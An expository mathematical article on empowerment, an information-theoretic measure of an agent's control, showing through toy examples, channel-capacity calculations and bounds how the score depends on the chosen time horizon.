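# How empowerment, as a measure of an agent's control, depends on its time horizon

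## What is empowerment, and what does its horizon fix?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a program, has over its own future. It depends only on how the agent's actions affect what comes later, not on what the agent wants. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the idea in 2005. Every empowerment score is calculated for a particular horizon, which is the number of steps between the start of the agent's actions and the moment at which one checks the state of the world. The same agent in the same place can score quite differently at different horizons.

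Designers have to build a new utility function, the set of rules that determines which situations an artificial agent prefers, for each task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, objected to this and looked for a common benefit that sugar brings to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person. They concluded that each gives its owner more options. Players of the board game Othello already use a crude measure of options called mobility, the number of moves open to a player. But counting moves is unreliable because different moves can lead to the same result, and one move can lead to different results on different occasions.

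Empowerment uses information theory to measure an agent's control. An agent injects information into the world by acting and later recovers some of it through its sensors. The more it can recover, the more control it has. An agent with a hundred actions has no control if it perceives the same result from all of them, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from. Researchers have since used the measure to drive agents that have no assigned task. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study it as one candidate for measuring the power people keep when AI systems act around them.

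### From actions to bits

A *state* is a full description of the world at one step. In a grid with a single agent, the state is the cell the agent is in. An *action* is a move open to the agent at a step, such as going left. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every state and action. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) gives an example with three states, where taking action A in state 1 keeps the agent there with probability 0.9. After two A's in a row, the agent is still in state 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because an agent that leaves on the first A cannot return on the second.

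*Mutual information* is the amount that one variable reveals, on average, about another. It rests on entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a coin with two heads has none. The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty about Y minus whatever uncertainty remains once one knows X:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

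If one person tosses a fair coin and tells a friend the result over the phone, the mutual information between the toss and what the friend hears is one bit if the line is clear and zero if the friend hears only static.

A *channel* is a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs with given probabilities, and its *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. For example, Jung and colleagues imagine an agent with a hundred actions, ninety-nine of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks evenly among the hundred, the outcome is nearly always the same, and the mutual information is roughly 0.08 bits. If it picks the last action half the time, the mutual information rises to one bit, which is the channel's capacity. This matches the intuition that the agent has only two distinct options.

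Empowerment is the capacity of one particular channel, the one from a sequence of actions to a later state:

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1 \ldots a_n)} I(A_1 \ldots A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the state the agent starts from, *n* is the horizon, A₁…Aₙ are the actions and Sₙ is the state *n* steps later. Klyubin and colleagues originally used the agent's sensor reading instead of the state. The two versions are equivalent when the sensor reports the full state, and the state version is simpler to work with. The formula has hardly changed in twenty years. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) restates it as "potential empowerment" to distinguish it from the information that an agent's actual behaviour transmits.

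The maximisation runs over ways the agent might choose its actions, but the result is used only to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do. A prisoner who never tries the unlocked door has the same empowerment as one who does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the exercise to taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

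### Counting states, and what noise changes

In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one result, the formula shrinks to a count. Once one knows the actions, no uncertainty about the final state remains, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of the final state. Entropy is greatest when every possible outcome is equally likely. The agent can always arrange that: for each state it can reach, it picks one sequence that leads there and gives all the picked sequences equal probability. The result, which Ji and colleagues prove as a lemma, is

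$$E_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

where Rₙ(s) is the set of states the agent can occupy at exactly step *n*.

An agent that turns left or right at each of two junctions has four possible routes. If each route ends in a different room, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If left-right and right-left end in the same room, the agent still has four routes but can reach only three rooms, so its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If all four routes end in the same room, its empowerment is zero.

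A cell the agent can visit on the way but can't occupy at step *n* adds nothing to its *n*-step empowerment. On an open grid where the agent can step in four directions or stay put, Klyubin and colleagues give the *n*-step score as log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), which is log₂ 5 at one step and log₂ 13 at two. This counts every cell within *n* steps, because the agent can arrive early and wait. Without the option of staying put, the count drops to 4 cells at one step and 9 at two, because the agent can't be on its starting cell after an odd number of moves or on a neighbouring cell after an even number.

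When actions have noisy results, counting the reachable states can overstate empowerment. Suppose left and right each produce the other's result one time in ten. The agent can still reach two states, so counting would give one bit, but someone who finds the agent on the left can no longer be sure that it chose left. The capacity is 1 − H(0.1), about 0.53 bits, and by symmetry the agent achieves it by choosing each action half the time. Most noisy environments lack this symmetry, so researchers compute the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972.

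The algorithm assigns a probability to each action sequence and improves these probabilities round by round. It usually starts with equal probabilities. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that any starting probabilities work if none is zero, because each update multiplies the previous values and a zero would stay zero.

1. Work out how likely each final state is if the agent draws its sequence from the current list. Call this mixture q(s′).
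2. For each sequence *a*, measure how far its own results stand out from the mixture: $d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{q(s')}$.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the list so that it sums to one.

The average of d(a), weighted by the current probabilities, is the running estimate of empowerment, and the rounds end when it barely changes. In the example of two junctions with a shared room, each of the four sequences starts at ¼, so the shared room has probability ½ and the other two rooms ¼ each. Left-left and right-right have d = 2, while the two sequences that share a room have d = 1. After multiplying and rescaling, the sequence probabilities are ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓. Every room now has probability ⅓, and the estimate has risen from 1.5 bits to log₂ 3. In a deterministic world one round is enough. With noise, the results of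 different sequences overlap and the probabilities take longer to settle, but the estimate still rises steadily towards the true capacity. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, cite the guarantee that the number of rounds needed to come within a given error grows at most in proportion to one over that error.

The difficulty is that the list of action sequences grows quickly with the horizon. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) puts the number of sequences at |A|ⁿ, where |A| is the number of actions and n is the number of steps, so each extra step multiplies the list by |A|. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences at five steps and nearly ten million at ten. Pinto and Ribeiro work on a communication problem whose inputs are strings of bits, which are as numerous as the action sequences of a two-action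 agent. Even with graphics processors, they stop at strings of length 31. This growth is probably one reason published horizons tend to be short. Jung and colleagues, for example, typically use three or five steps.

### Three settings in one number

In the formula, *n* is both the length of the action sequence and the time at which one reads the state. It also implicitly determines which parts of the world can affect the score.

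The length of the action sequence limits empowerment. An agent with |A| actions can produce at most |A|ⁿ distinguishable results in n steps, so its empowerment can't exceed n log₂|A| bits. In any environment, an agent with two actions has at most one bit of empowerment over one step and ten bits over ten steps.

Empowerment is calculated from a single reading at step *n*, so it counts only the effects present at that step. If the agent can light a lamp at step 2 and the lamp always burns out by step 4, then at horizon 5 the lamp contributes nothing, and neither does an effect that takes six steps to appear. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues described the final reading as momentary and noted that a sequence of readings could replace it.

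Empowerment over *n* steps also leaves out anything the agent cannot reach in *n* steps and anything that happens later. In one of the 2005 experiments, a grid contains a box that the agent can see and push. Close to the box, five-step empowerment goes as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent controls the box's position as well as its own. More than five cells away, it is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as if there were no box. Jung and colleagues found the same kind of boundary with a simulated taxi at a horizon of three steps. A waiting passenger raises empowerment at the pick-up point and at cells two steps away, where two moves and a pick-up take all three steps. Salge and colleagues observe that, at a horizon of one step, an agent shut in a room whose walls are a step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the measure's "foresight",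 and their maps of a single maze at one, two, five and ten steps look different for this reason.

The standard definition of empowerment uses one number, *n*, to set both how many actions the agent takes and when the state is read. Information theory doesn't require this. The agent could act twice and the state could be read eight steps later, and the channel's capacity would still be well defined. Raising *n* to look further ahead therefore also gives the agent more actions, so a change in the score may come from the later reading, the extra actions, or both.

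Empowerment also depends on whether the agent can react to what it sees along the way, which the horizon doesn't settle. In the standard *open-loop* definition, the agent fixes all *n* actions in advance. In a *closed-loop* version, later actions can depend on what the agent has seen so far. The two versions give the same value in a deterministic world, since an agent that knows the rules learns nothing by looking, but they can differ a lot when there is noise. Suppose that at the first step a switch is randomly set to work normally or in reverse, with equal probability. At the second step the agent presses it up or down, and the final state records only whether a light is on. An agent that chose its press in advance has zero bits of control over the light, while an agent that can first see how the switch is set has one bit.

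Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop form and note that it can never score lower than the open-loop one, because an agent can always ignore what it sees. Most work up to 2013 had used the open-loop form. That year, Salge and colleagues guessed that the difference would be small in most scenarios, while the closed-loop form would take much more computation. The difference may well be small in mazes, but the switch shows that it can't be small in general.

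### States that no action can leave

An *absorbing state* is one that no action can leave, such as death or permanent shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call this a "terminal state": every action returns the agent to that state with probability one. They argue for a different measure of power because they think empowerment gives unintuitive results in some situations.

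Empowerment in an absorbing state is zero at every horizon. Whatever actions the agent takes, it is still in the same state at step *n*, so Rₙ(s) has a single member and log₂ 1 = 0. Klyubin and colleagues relied on this in 2005 when they considered adding a predator to their maze. If we assume that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, its empowerment drops to zero without a special term for being eaten.

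Salge and colleagues treat vanishing empowerment as equivalent to death, which they think gives an empowerment-seeking agent a natural aversion to dying. At a fixed horizon, death implies zero empowerment, but not the reverse. For example, a passenger in a sealed train compartment may be unable to do anything with a lasting effect until the doors open in twenty minutes. Their empowerment is zero at a horizon of ten minutes, the same as a dead person's, but above zero at thirty minutes. Zero empowerment at horizon *n* means that none of the agent's choices makes a difference at step *n*, but the agent may still have choices after that.

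The converse case, a positive score close to an absorbing state, also appears in the three-state world of Jung and colleagues, where state 3 is absorbing. From state 2, the agent can either avoid state 3 or enter it. The table below gives the effective number of outcomes the agent can bring about from state 2, which is 2 raised to the score in bits.

| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
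| State 2, even choice among sequences | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| State 2, best choice (empowerment) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that is equally likely to pick any long sequence nearly always ends up in state 3, so the first row falls towards 1. The maximisation in the definition of empowerment removes that effect, and the score from state 2 stays at one bit throughout. This seems a fair description of the agent's position, because it has two possible futures, in state 3 or out of it, and can stay out for as long as it likes.

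Many agents have no such choice. A machine whose battery nobody will recharge can run its motor or save power, but it will stop either way. An end is *unavoidable* if absorption happens with probability one whatever the agent does. Before absorption, the agent's actions may still affect the state at step *n*, so its empowerment may be well above zero. How should we interpret a positive score for an agent that has not yet reached an end it cannot avoid?

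## Why does a short horizon credit an agent that can only postpone the end?

A positive score before an unavoidable end means that the agent's choices still make some difference at step *n*. The only difference may be whether the end has come by then. Two small deterministic worlds illustrate this.

In the *fuse*, the agent can hold on or let go at each step. Letting go ends the run, and if the agent holds on ten times in a row, the run ends at step 11 whatever it does. The agent can therefore choose when the run ends, within that limit, but it always reaches the same ended state. In the *fork*, the agent's first action, left or right, puts it in one of two states, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. It can choose which of the two it ends in, but it can't delay the end.

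Both worlds are deterministic, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can occupy at exactly step *n*. In the fuse world, there are 16 possible sequences of four actions. In one of them, the agent holds on every time and is still going at step 4. In the other 15, it lets go at some point and reaches the ended state. An agent that let go at step 1 still counts as being in that state at step 4. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state the same convention for runs that stop early, repeating the absorbing state until the window is full. The agent therefore has two possible states at step 4, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

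The score is highest when the agent has a one-half probability of choosing the sequence that holds on at every step. This gives one bit at every step from 1 to 10, even though at step 4, for example, only one sequence in 16 keeps the run going. At step 11 all 2,048 sequences lead to the ended state, so the score is zero from then on.

The fork has two possible states at every horizon, so its score is always one bit. The two agents therefore tie at any horizon up to ten. In the language of the 2005 papers, each has two futures to choose from, although only the agent in the fork can affect how things end.

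### Seven rooms and a reversal

A small change to the fuse example breaks the tie in favour of the wrong agent. Suppose the agent is in a building with seven rooms and, while the fuse burns, can stay where it is or move to any other room in one step. It can still let go at any time. At each step up to 10, it can be in any of the seven rooms or in the ended state, which makes eight possible endpoints, or 3 bits. At step 11, the ended state is the only possible endpoint.

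| Empowerment in bits at horizon | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuse with rooms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fork | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At horizon 10, the agent in the doomed building scores three times as high as the agent in the fork. At horizon 11, the agent in the building scores zero, and the ranking reverses. Adding branches to the fork would not solve the problem. The fork would need eight permanent branches to match the building's seven rooms, and one can always add more rooms.

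The drop at step 11 depends on counting only the states the agent can occupy at exactly step *n*. If we counted every state it could have visited along the way, the rooms would stay in the total and empowerment in the fuse with rooms would never fall below 3 bits.

The drop can't be predicted from the scores at shorter horizons, which may even rise. If the fuse is on the open grid described earlier, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Adding the ended state gives a score of log₂(2n² + 2n + 2), which is 2.58, 3.81, 5.95 and 7.79 bits at one, two, five and ten steps. Anyone who checked only these four scores would see control growing with the horizon, but at eleven steps the agent has none.

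In 2013 Salge and colleagues warned that the world can change drastically outside the "cone of view" of an *n*-step score. They were discussing mazes, where short horizons do fairly well because local and distant surroundings tend to resemble each other. A fuse lacks this regularity, since its first ten steps are alike and the eleventh is completely different. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, similarly criticizes empowerment for missing "non-local information" about an agent's control.

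A designer who knew that the fuse lasts ten steps could pick a longer horizon, but that number is usually unknown in advance, and long horizons have drawbacks. One is the amount of computation. With the building's eight actions (seven rooms and letting go), a general calculation already has to list about 1.07 billion sequences at ten steps. *Value iteration*, the standard way to calculate the long-run value of a state, avoids such lists by passing values back from each state to the ones before it, so a distant end can affect the values of much earlier states. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* points out that the standard calculation of empowerment instead solves each state separately, without using results from neighbouring states. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes another drawback. As the horizon grows, the states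 reachable from different starting points become more and more alike, until the score no longer distinguishes between starting points.

Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary. This matters here because the choice between a horizon of ten and one of eleven determines which of two agents appears to have more control. The objection might be minor if every agent's score rose smoothly with *n*.

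### Where the bits come from

Two agents can have the same score for quite different reasons, and it is possible to separate them exactly. Let Bₙ record whether the run has ended by step *n*: 0 if it hasn't, 1 if it has. Anyone who knows the state at step *n* also knows Bₙ, because ended states are recognisable as such. Adding Bₙ to the reading therefore changes nothing:

$$I(A; S_n) = I(A; B_n, S_n)$$

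Here *A* stands for the whole action sequence. The next step uses the chain rule of mutual information, which appears in lecture notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science. The information that *A* carries about a pair of variables equals the information it carries about one of them, plus whatever it adds about the other once the first is known:

$$I(A; B_n, S_n) = I(A; B_n) + I(A; S_n \mid B_n)$$

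The last term is an average over the two values of Bₙ, weighted by their probabilities. Writing it out gives

$$I(A; S_n) = I(A; B_n) + P(B_n{=}0)\, I(A; S_n \mid B_n{=}0) + P(B_n{=}1)\, I(A; S_n \mid B_n{=}1)$$

The three terms are *timing*, *position while alive* and *which end*. Timing is the information about whether the run is over. Position while alive is the information about where the agent is, given that the run is still going, multiplied by the chance that it is still going. Which end is the information about which absorbing state the agent has landed in, given that it has landed in one, multiplied by the chance that it has. None of the terms can be negative, so none can exceed the total. For timing, this limit is an instance of a general rule in the information theory notes on MIT OpenCourseWare that a function of a variable never carries more information than the variable itself.

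The equation holds for any way of choosing the actions, with or without noise. To split an empowerment score, one uses the way that maximises the total. In the toy worlds, this makes every reachable endpoint equally likely.

In the plain fuse, the agent is still alive half the time, so the timing term is one bit. The other terms are zero because the agent has only one place to be while alive and only one possible end. In the fork, the run ends after the first action whatever the agent does, so the timing term is zero and the whole bit comes from which end the agent reaches.

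In the fuse with rooms, each of the eight endpoints has probability ⅛. The run has therefore ended with probability ⅛, and timing contributes H(⅛), about 0.54 bits. With probability ⅞ the agent is in one of seven rooms, which contributes ⅞ × log₂ 7, about 2.46 bits. The total is 3 bits.

| World | Horizon | Timing | Position while alive | Which end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | 1 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
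| Fuse with rooms | 1 to 10 | 0.54 | 2.46 | 0 | 3 |
| Either fuse | 11 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fork | any | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the score in the building has little to do with postponing the end. Suppose the agent can no longer let go, so that the run lasts exactly ten steps whatever it does. The contribution from timing falls to zero, but the agent still scores log₂ 7, about 2.81 bits, at every horizon up to ten. That is nearly two bits more than the agent in the fork scores, although this agent can only walk about while it waits. In both the plain fuse and the building, the bits come from differences that the end wipes out.

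A short horizon can also lead to the opposite mistake of giving very little credit to a choice that lasts. Suppose the building where the agent can let go has two exits that lead to different permanent states, and the agent lands in the first state if it is still inside when the fuse runs out. Up to step 10, there are nine endpoints, so the score is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Of that, 0.76 bits come from timing, 2.18 from position while alive, and only 0.22 from which permanent state the agent reaches. The one choice with a permanent effect therefore makes up about 7% of the score at horizon 10. From step 11, the score is one bit, all of it from that choice.

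Adding an eighth room instead of the second exit would also make nine endpoints, so at horizon 10 either addition raises empowerment by the same amount, about 0.17 bits. At horizon 11, the second exit raises it by one bit and the eighth room doesn't raise it at all.

One could also score the parts separately. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) notes that the counting rule works for any finite future variable that the actions determine, not just for the state. Applied to Bₙ alone, it gives one bit for either fuse up to step 10 and zero for the fork. Applied to the end the agent eventually reaches, it gives zero for either fuse and one bit for the fork, at every horizon. These scores don't generally add up to empowerment, because maximizing each one can require a different way of choosing actions. In the building with one exit, the agent can get up to one bit from whether the run has ended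 and up to 2.81 bits from the choice of room, but it can't reach both maximums at once, because it can't be in a room if it lets go.

### The score is right about step *n*

The arithmetic contains no mistake. Someone who looks at the fuse at step 10 and finds the run still going can infer that the agent held on every time. If the run is over, the agent must have let go. Either way the observer learns something that was up to the agent, and one bit is the right measure of it. Someone who looks at step 11 learns nothing about what the agent did, and zero is right too. The error comes in when one reads the score at step 10 as a measure of control over the eventual outcome. (Whether delay deserves some credit of its own is a separate question, and the answer wouldn't change either number.)

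This error is easy to make, partly because the case for empowerment was about the long run from the start. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues set out to capture a striving towards situations where "in the long term one could do many different things". But their formula looks only *n* steps ahead, so it covers the long term only if *n* is large enough. An agent that can do many different things for ten steps and then nothing scores well at *n* = 10, even though it has no long-term options.

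They also counted it as an advantage that the measure doesn't depend on what actions or states mean. This property comes from Shannon's theory, in which, as Weaver explains in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent as information. A bit about whether the run has ended yet therefore counts the same as a bit about which of two permanent states the agent will be in. Ignoring meaning lets one formula cover both bacteria and chimpanzees, and it is hard to see how the formula could favour differences that matter without losing that generality.

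A longer horizon removes only some of the bits that don't matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a robot has two possible policies for assisting a human, who has one of four possible goals. Under one policy, the human controls seven switches that serve none of the goals, and the robot blocks every route to a goal. Under the other, the switches are frozen and the human can reach whichever goal they have. Over three steps, empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and about 3.70 bits with the goals, so a robot that maximises empowerment would give the human the switches and block the goals.

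Their version of empowerment uses the whole history, but using only the final state gives the same ranking. In three steps the human can flip up to three of the seven switches, giving 64 possible settings, or 6 bits. With the goals available, the human can end up at any of the four or at none, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. A longer horizon doesn't reverse this ranking, because the switches never stop working. From seven steps on, all 128 settings are reachable, so the board gives 7 bits. The fuse is the easier case because its misleading bits expire, so a long enough horizon excludes them.

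Someone who reads the score as control over the outcome will also misjudge how an agent that maximises it would behave. The aversion to dying that Salge and colleagues expected of such an agent depends on the horizon. Suppose an agent in the plain fuse always picks the action leading to the state with the highest *n*-step score. When it can hold on *r* more times, its score is one bit if *n* is at most *r*, and zero otherwise. The shorter its horizon, the longer it prefers to hold on. At a horizon of one step, it prefers to hold on for the first nine steps and is indifferent at the tenth. At a horizon of five steps, it is indifferent after the first five, because holding on and letting go then both lead to a score of zero. At a horizon of ten steps, it is indifferent from the start. The preference disappears within a single step because the fuse is perfectly reliable until it runs out. Where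 survival at each step is a matter of chance, the score falls gradually.

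## How quickly does the credit fade when survival is uncertain?

Suppose the agent faces a risk at every step instead of a ten-step fuse. It survives a cautious action with probability 0.9, while a reckless action ends the run immediately. The run has no fixed last step, but it must eventually end, because the chance of surviving *n* cautious steps is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. If the agent is always cautious, the run ends at step 10 on average, about as late as with the fuse.

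There are 2ⁿ sequences of *n* actions, and only the all-cautious one can leave the agent alive at step *n*. Every other sequence contains a reckless action and leads to the ended state for certain. Sequences with identical results count as a single input, so the channel has just two. One always gives "ended", and the other gives "alive" with probability q = 0.9ⁿ and "ended" otherwise. Information theorists call this a *Z-channel*, because a diagram of its three possible transitions looks like the letter Z. *On Linear Operator Channels over Finite Fields* (2010) gives its capacity, which in terms of q is

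$$E_n = \log_2\left(1 + q(1-q)^{(1-q)/q}\right)$$

At one step, q is 0.9, so the exponent is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Since 0.1 to the power one ninth is about 0.774, the score is log₂(1 + 0.9 × 0.774), or 0.763 bits.

| Horizon | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving if always cautious (q) | 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.349 | 0.122 | 0.0052 |
| Empowerment in bits | 0.763 | 0.398 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.0027 |
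| How often the best choice of inputs is all-cautious | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With the fuse, the score stayed at one bit for ten steps and then dropped to zero. When survival depends on chance, the score starts below one bit because a run may have ended through either recklessness or bad luck. At ten steps, even the all-cautious sequence fails about 65% of the time, so the fact that a run has ended reveals little about what the agent chose. An agent that is still alive must have been cautious throughout, but survival becomes less likely with each added step.

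The last row of the table barely changes after the first few steps. Kumar and Manolakos (2012), in *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e*, prove that achieving the capacity of a two-input channel always requires using each input with a probability above 1/e, or about 0.368. The Z-channel approaches that limit as its capacity goes to zero. At 50 steps, the calculation therefore still assigns the all-cautious sequence a probability of 37%, although that sequence fails 199 times in 200.

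For small q, the formula simplifies. The factor (1 − q)^((1 − q)/q) tends to 1/e, and log₂(1 + x) is close to x/ln 2 when x is small, so the score is about q/(e ln 2), or 0.53q. Once q is this small, the credit for postponing the end is proportional to the chance of having postponed it, and each extra step of horizon reduces that credit by about a tenth.

Because q never reaches zero, neither does the score. In the plain fuse, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected *n*-step score at the next state becomes indifferent once its horizon reaches past the end. Here the same agent prefers caution at every horizon, because a reckless action leads to a score of zero and a cautious one to 0.9 times a positive number. The preference weakens from 0.69 bits at a horizon of one step to 0.0025 bits at fifty.

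### A bound for worlds with one end

The Z-channel covers a living agent with only one place to be. In general it may be in many states, and some action sequences may be riskier than others. Suppose a finite world has one unavoidable end and *k* other states, and let qₙ be the highest probability, over all action sequences, of still being alive at step *n*. Then, as long as qₙ is below one,

$$E_n \le \max\{-\log_2(1-q_n),\; q_n \log_2 k\}$$

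Both terms go to zero with qₙ, so empowerment has to follow.

The proof uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(p‖r), which is the average, over outcomes drawn from a distribution p, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome is under p than under a reference distribution r. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm already used it: d(a) is the divergence of one sequence's results from the current mixture. Capacity is the smallest worst-case divergence that any choice of reference can achieve:

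$$C = \min_r \max_a D(p_a \,\|\, r)$$

Here pₐ is the distribution of final states after action sequence *a*. Kumar and Manolakos attribute this identity to Gallager and Ryabko and describe capacity as the radius of the smallest "information ball" that contains the results of every input. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves the identity for any channel with finitely many outputs, and Ji and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a closed-loop form of empowerment.

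The identity is useful because any reference gives an upper limit on capacity. A reference that spreads its probability evenly over all k + 1 states gives a limit of log₂(k + 1). A better reference for a dying agent assigns probability 1 − qₙ to "ended" and divides the remaining qₙ evenly among the other *k* states. Deriving the bound from this reference takes three steps.

1. Take any action sequence and let *s* be its probability of leaving the agent alive at step *n*. By definition, *s* is at most qₙ.
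2. For a given *s*, the divergence is greatest when a surviving agent is always in the same state, since spreading it over several states brings it closer to the even reference. The divergence is therefore at most $f(s) = (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-q_n} + s\log_2\frac{sk}{q_n}$.
3. The graph of f curves upwards, so between 0 and qₙ it is highest at one of the two ends. At s = 0 it equals −log₂(1 − qₙ), and at s = qₙ it equals qₙ log₂ k.

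The first term in the bound comes from sequences that are sure to end the run, and the second from sequences that survive as often as possible. The proof uses only the final distribution of each sequence, so it also works for closed-loop empowerment if qₙ is the highest survival probability over all ways of reacting.

### How tight the bound is

In the cautious-or-reckless world, k = 1, so the second term is zero and the bound is −log₂(1 − q). As the horizon grows, the ratio of this bound to the true score tends to e, about 2.7. At fifty steps the bound is 0.0075 bits and the true score is 0.0027. At one step the bound is 3.32 bits, which is useless because counting the two states already limits the score to 1 bit.

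The bound can be exact in the building with seven rooms. Suppose the agent can still let go there, but each step now kills it with probability 0.1. If it never lets go and picks its final room uniformly at random, an observer at step *n* finds it in a room with probability q and learns log₂ 7 bits, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent then achieves q log₂ 7 bits. The bound equals this when its second term is the larger one, which for seven rooms happens when q is below about 0.78. The agent's empowerment is therefore q log₂ 7 bits from three steps on.

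| Empowerment in bits at horizon | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One living state | 0.763 | 0.398 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.0027 |
| Bound for one living state | 3.32 | 1.29 | 0.619 | 0.187 | 0.0075 |
| Seven rooms | 2.56 | 1.66 | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.014 |
| Bound for seven rooms | 3.32 | 1.66 | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.014 |
| Fork | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent with one living state scores below the fork at every horizon, so uncertainty has broken the tie between them in the right direction. The agent with seven rooms is still ahead of the fork at nine steps, with 1.09 bits, and falls behind at ten. The ranking therefore still reverses, as it did with the fuse, but the agent's score now falls gradually instead of suddenly. Calculating it at a few short horizons would at least show the decline.

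At horizons of three steps or more, the best choice of actions never includes letting go. The agent already reaches the ended state by chance often enough that choosing it deliberately would lose more information than it adds. The remaining score comes entirely from which room the agent is in, which is the position term when the score is split into three parts.

The bound requires a single end. In the fork, qₙ is zero from step 1 on, yet the score is one bit. The bound also gives no information when the agent can avoid the end, as in the three-state world of Jung and colleagues, because qₙ is then one at every horizon and the first term is infinite. Credit fades only partly in that world. From state 1, the effective number of outcomes rises from 1.71 at one step to 2.17 at two, then falls to 2.02 at five, still above the 1 that an agent with no influence would score.

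### Why survival falls geometrically

In the examples, qₙ falls by the same factor at every step because the danger never changes. In other worlds the danger depends on where the agent is, so a clever agent might keep finding safer places. But in a finite world with an unavoidable end, finding safer places can't help the agent for long.

An agent that follows a fixed rule always takes the same action in the same state. The shortest route from any state to the end visits no state twice, so it takes at most *k* steps. The agent therefore has some chance of reaching the end within *k* steps from any state, and its chance of surviving *k* steps from even the safest state, ρ, is less than one. Each block of *k* steps multiplies its chance of being alive by at most ρ. *On the convergence of optimistic policy iteration for stochastic shortest path problem* (Chen, 2018) shows that the probability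 of being alive at step *t* is at most ρ raised to the number of complete blocks in *t*. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) assumes that rules that choose actions at random also have some chance of reaching the end within *k* steps.

An action sequence isn't a fixed rule, since it may take different actions in the same state at different times. One can cover every way of acting by looking at how long the agent can expect to live. Let L(i) be the longest expected number of steps to the end from state *i*, over all fixed rules. It is finite, because survival under each rule falls geometrically and there are finitely many rules. One step uses up one step of life, so whatever action the agent takes in state *i*, the average of L over the next state, with the ended state counted as zero, is at most L(i) − 1. Otherwise a rule that took that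 action in state *i* would last longer than the longest. If L is the largest of the L(i), then

$$L(i) - 1 \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{L}\right) L(i)$$

so each step shrinks the expected remaining life by at least the factor 1 − 1/L. Chen relies on an inequality of this form for every state and action, with general positive weights in place of lifetimes. After *n* steps, the expected remaining life is at most L(1 − 1/L)ⁿ. A living agent always has at least one step to go, so its probability of being alive can't exceed this number:

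$$q_n \le L\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{L}\right)^n$$

In the cautious-or-reckless world, L is 10, so the bound is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. This bound decays at the right rate but is ten times too high.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses a closely related quantity called *transient time*, the longest expected time before an agent with a fixed rule settles into states it will keep returning to. When there is a single unavoidable end, that end is the only such state, so the transient time is L.

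A cruder limit needs only an upper bound L on the average lifetime. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, use Markov's inequality to show that the probability of lasting more than *n* steps is at most L/(n + 1). For L = 10 and n = 100, this gives about 0.1, while the geometric limit gives 0.00027. The geometric decay can fail in infinite worlds, where the agent may be able to achieve ever longer lives.

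### The horizon it takes to expose a postponing agent

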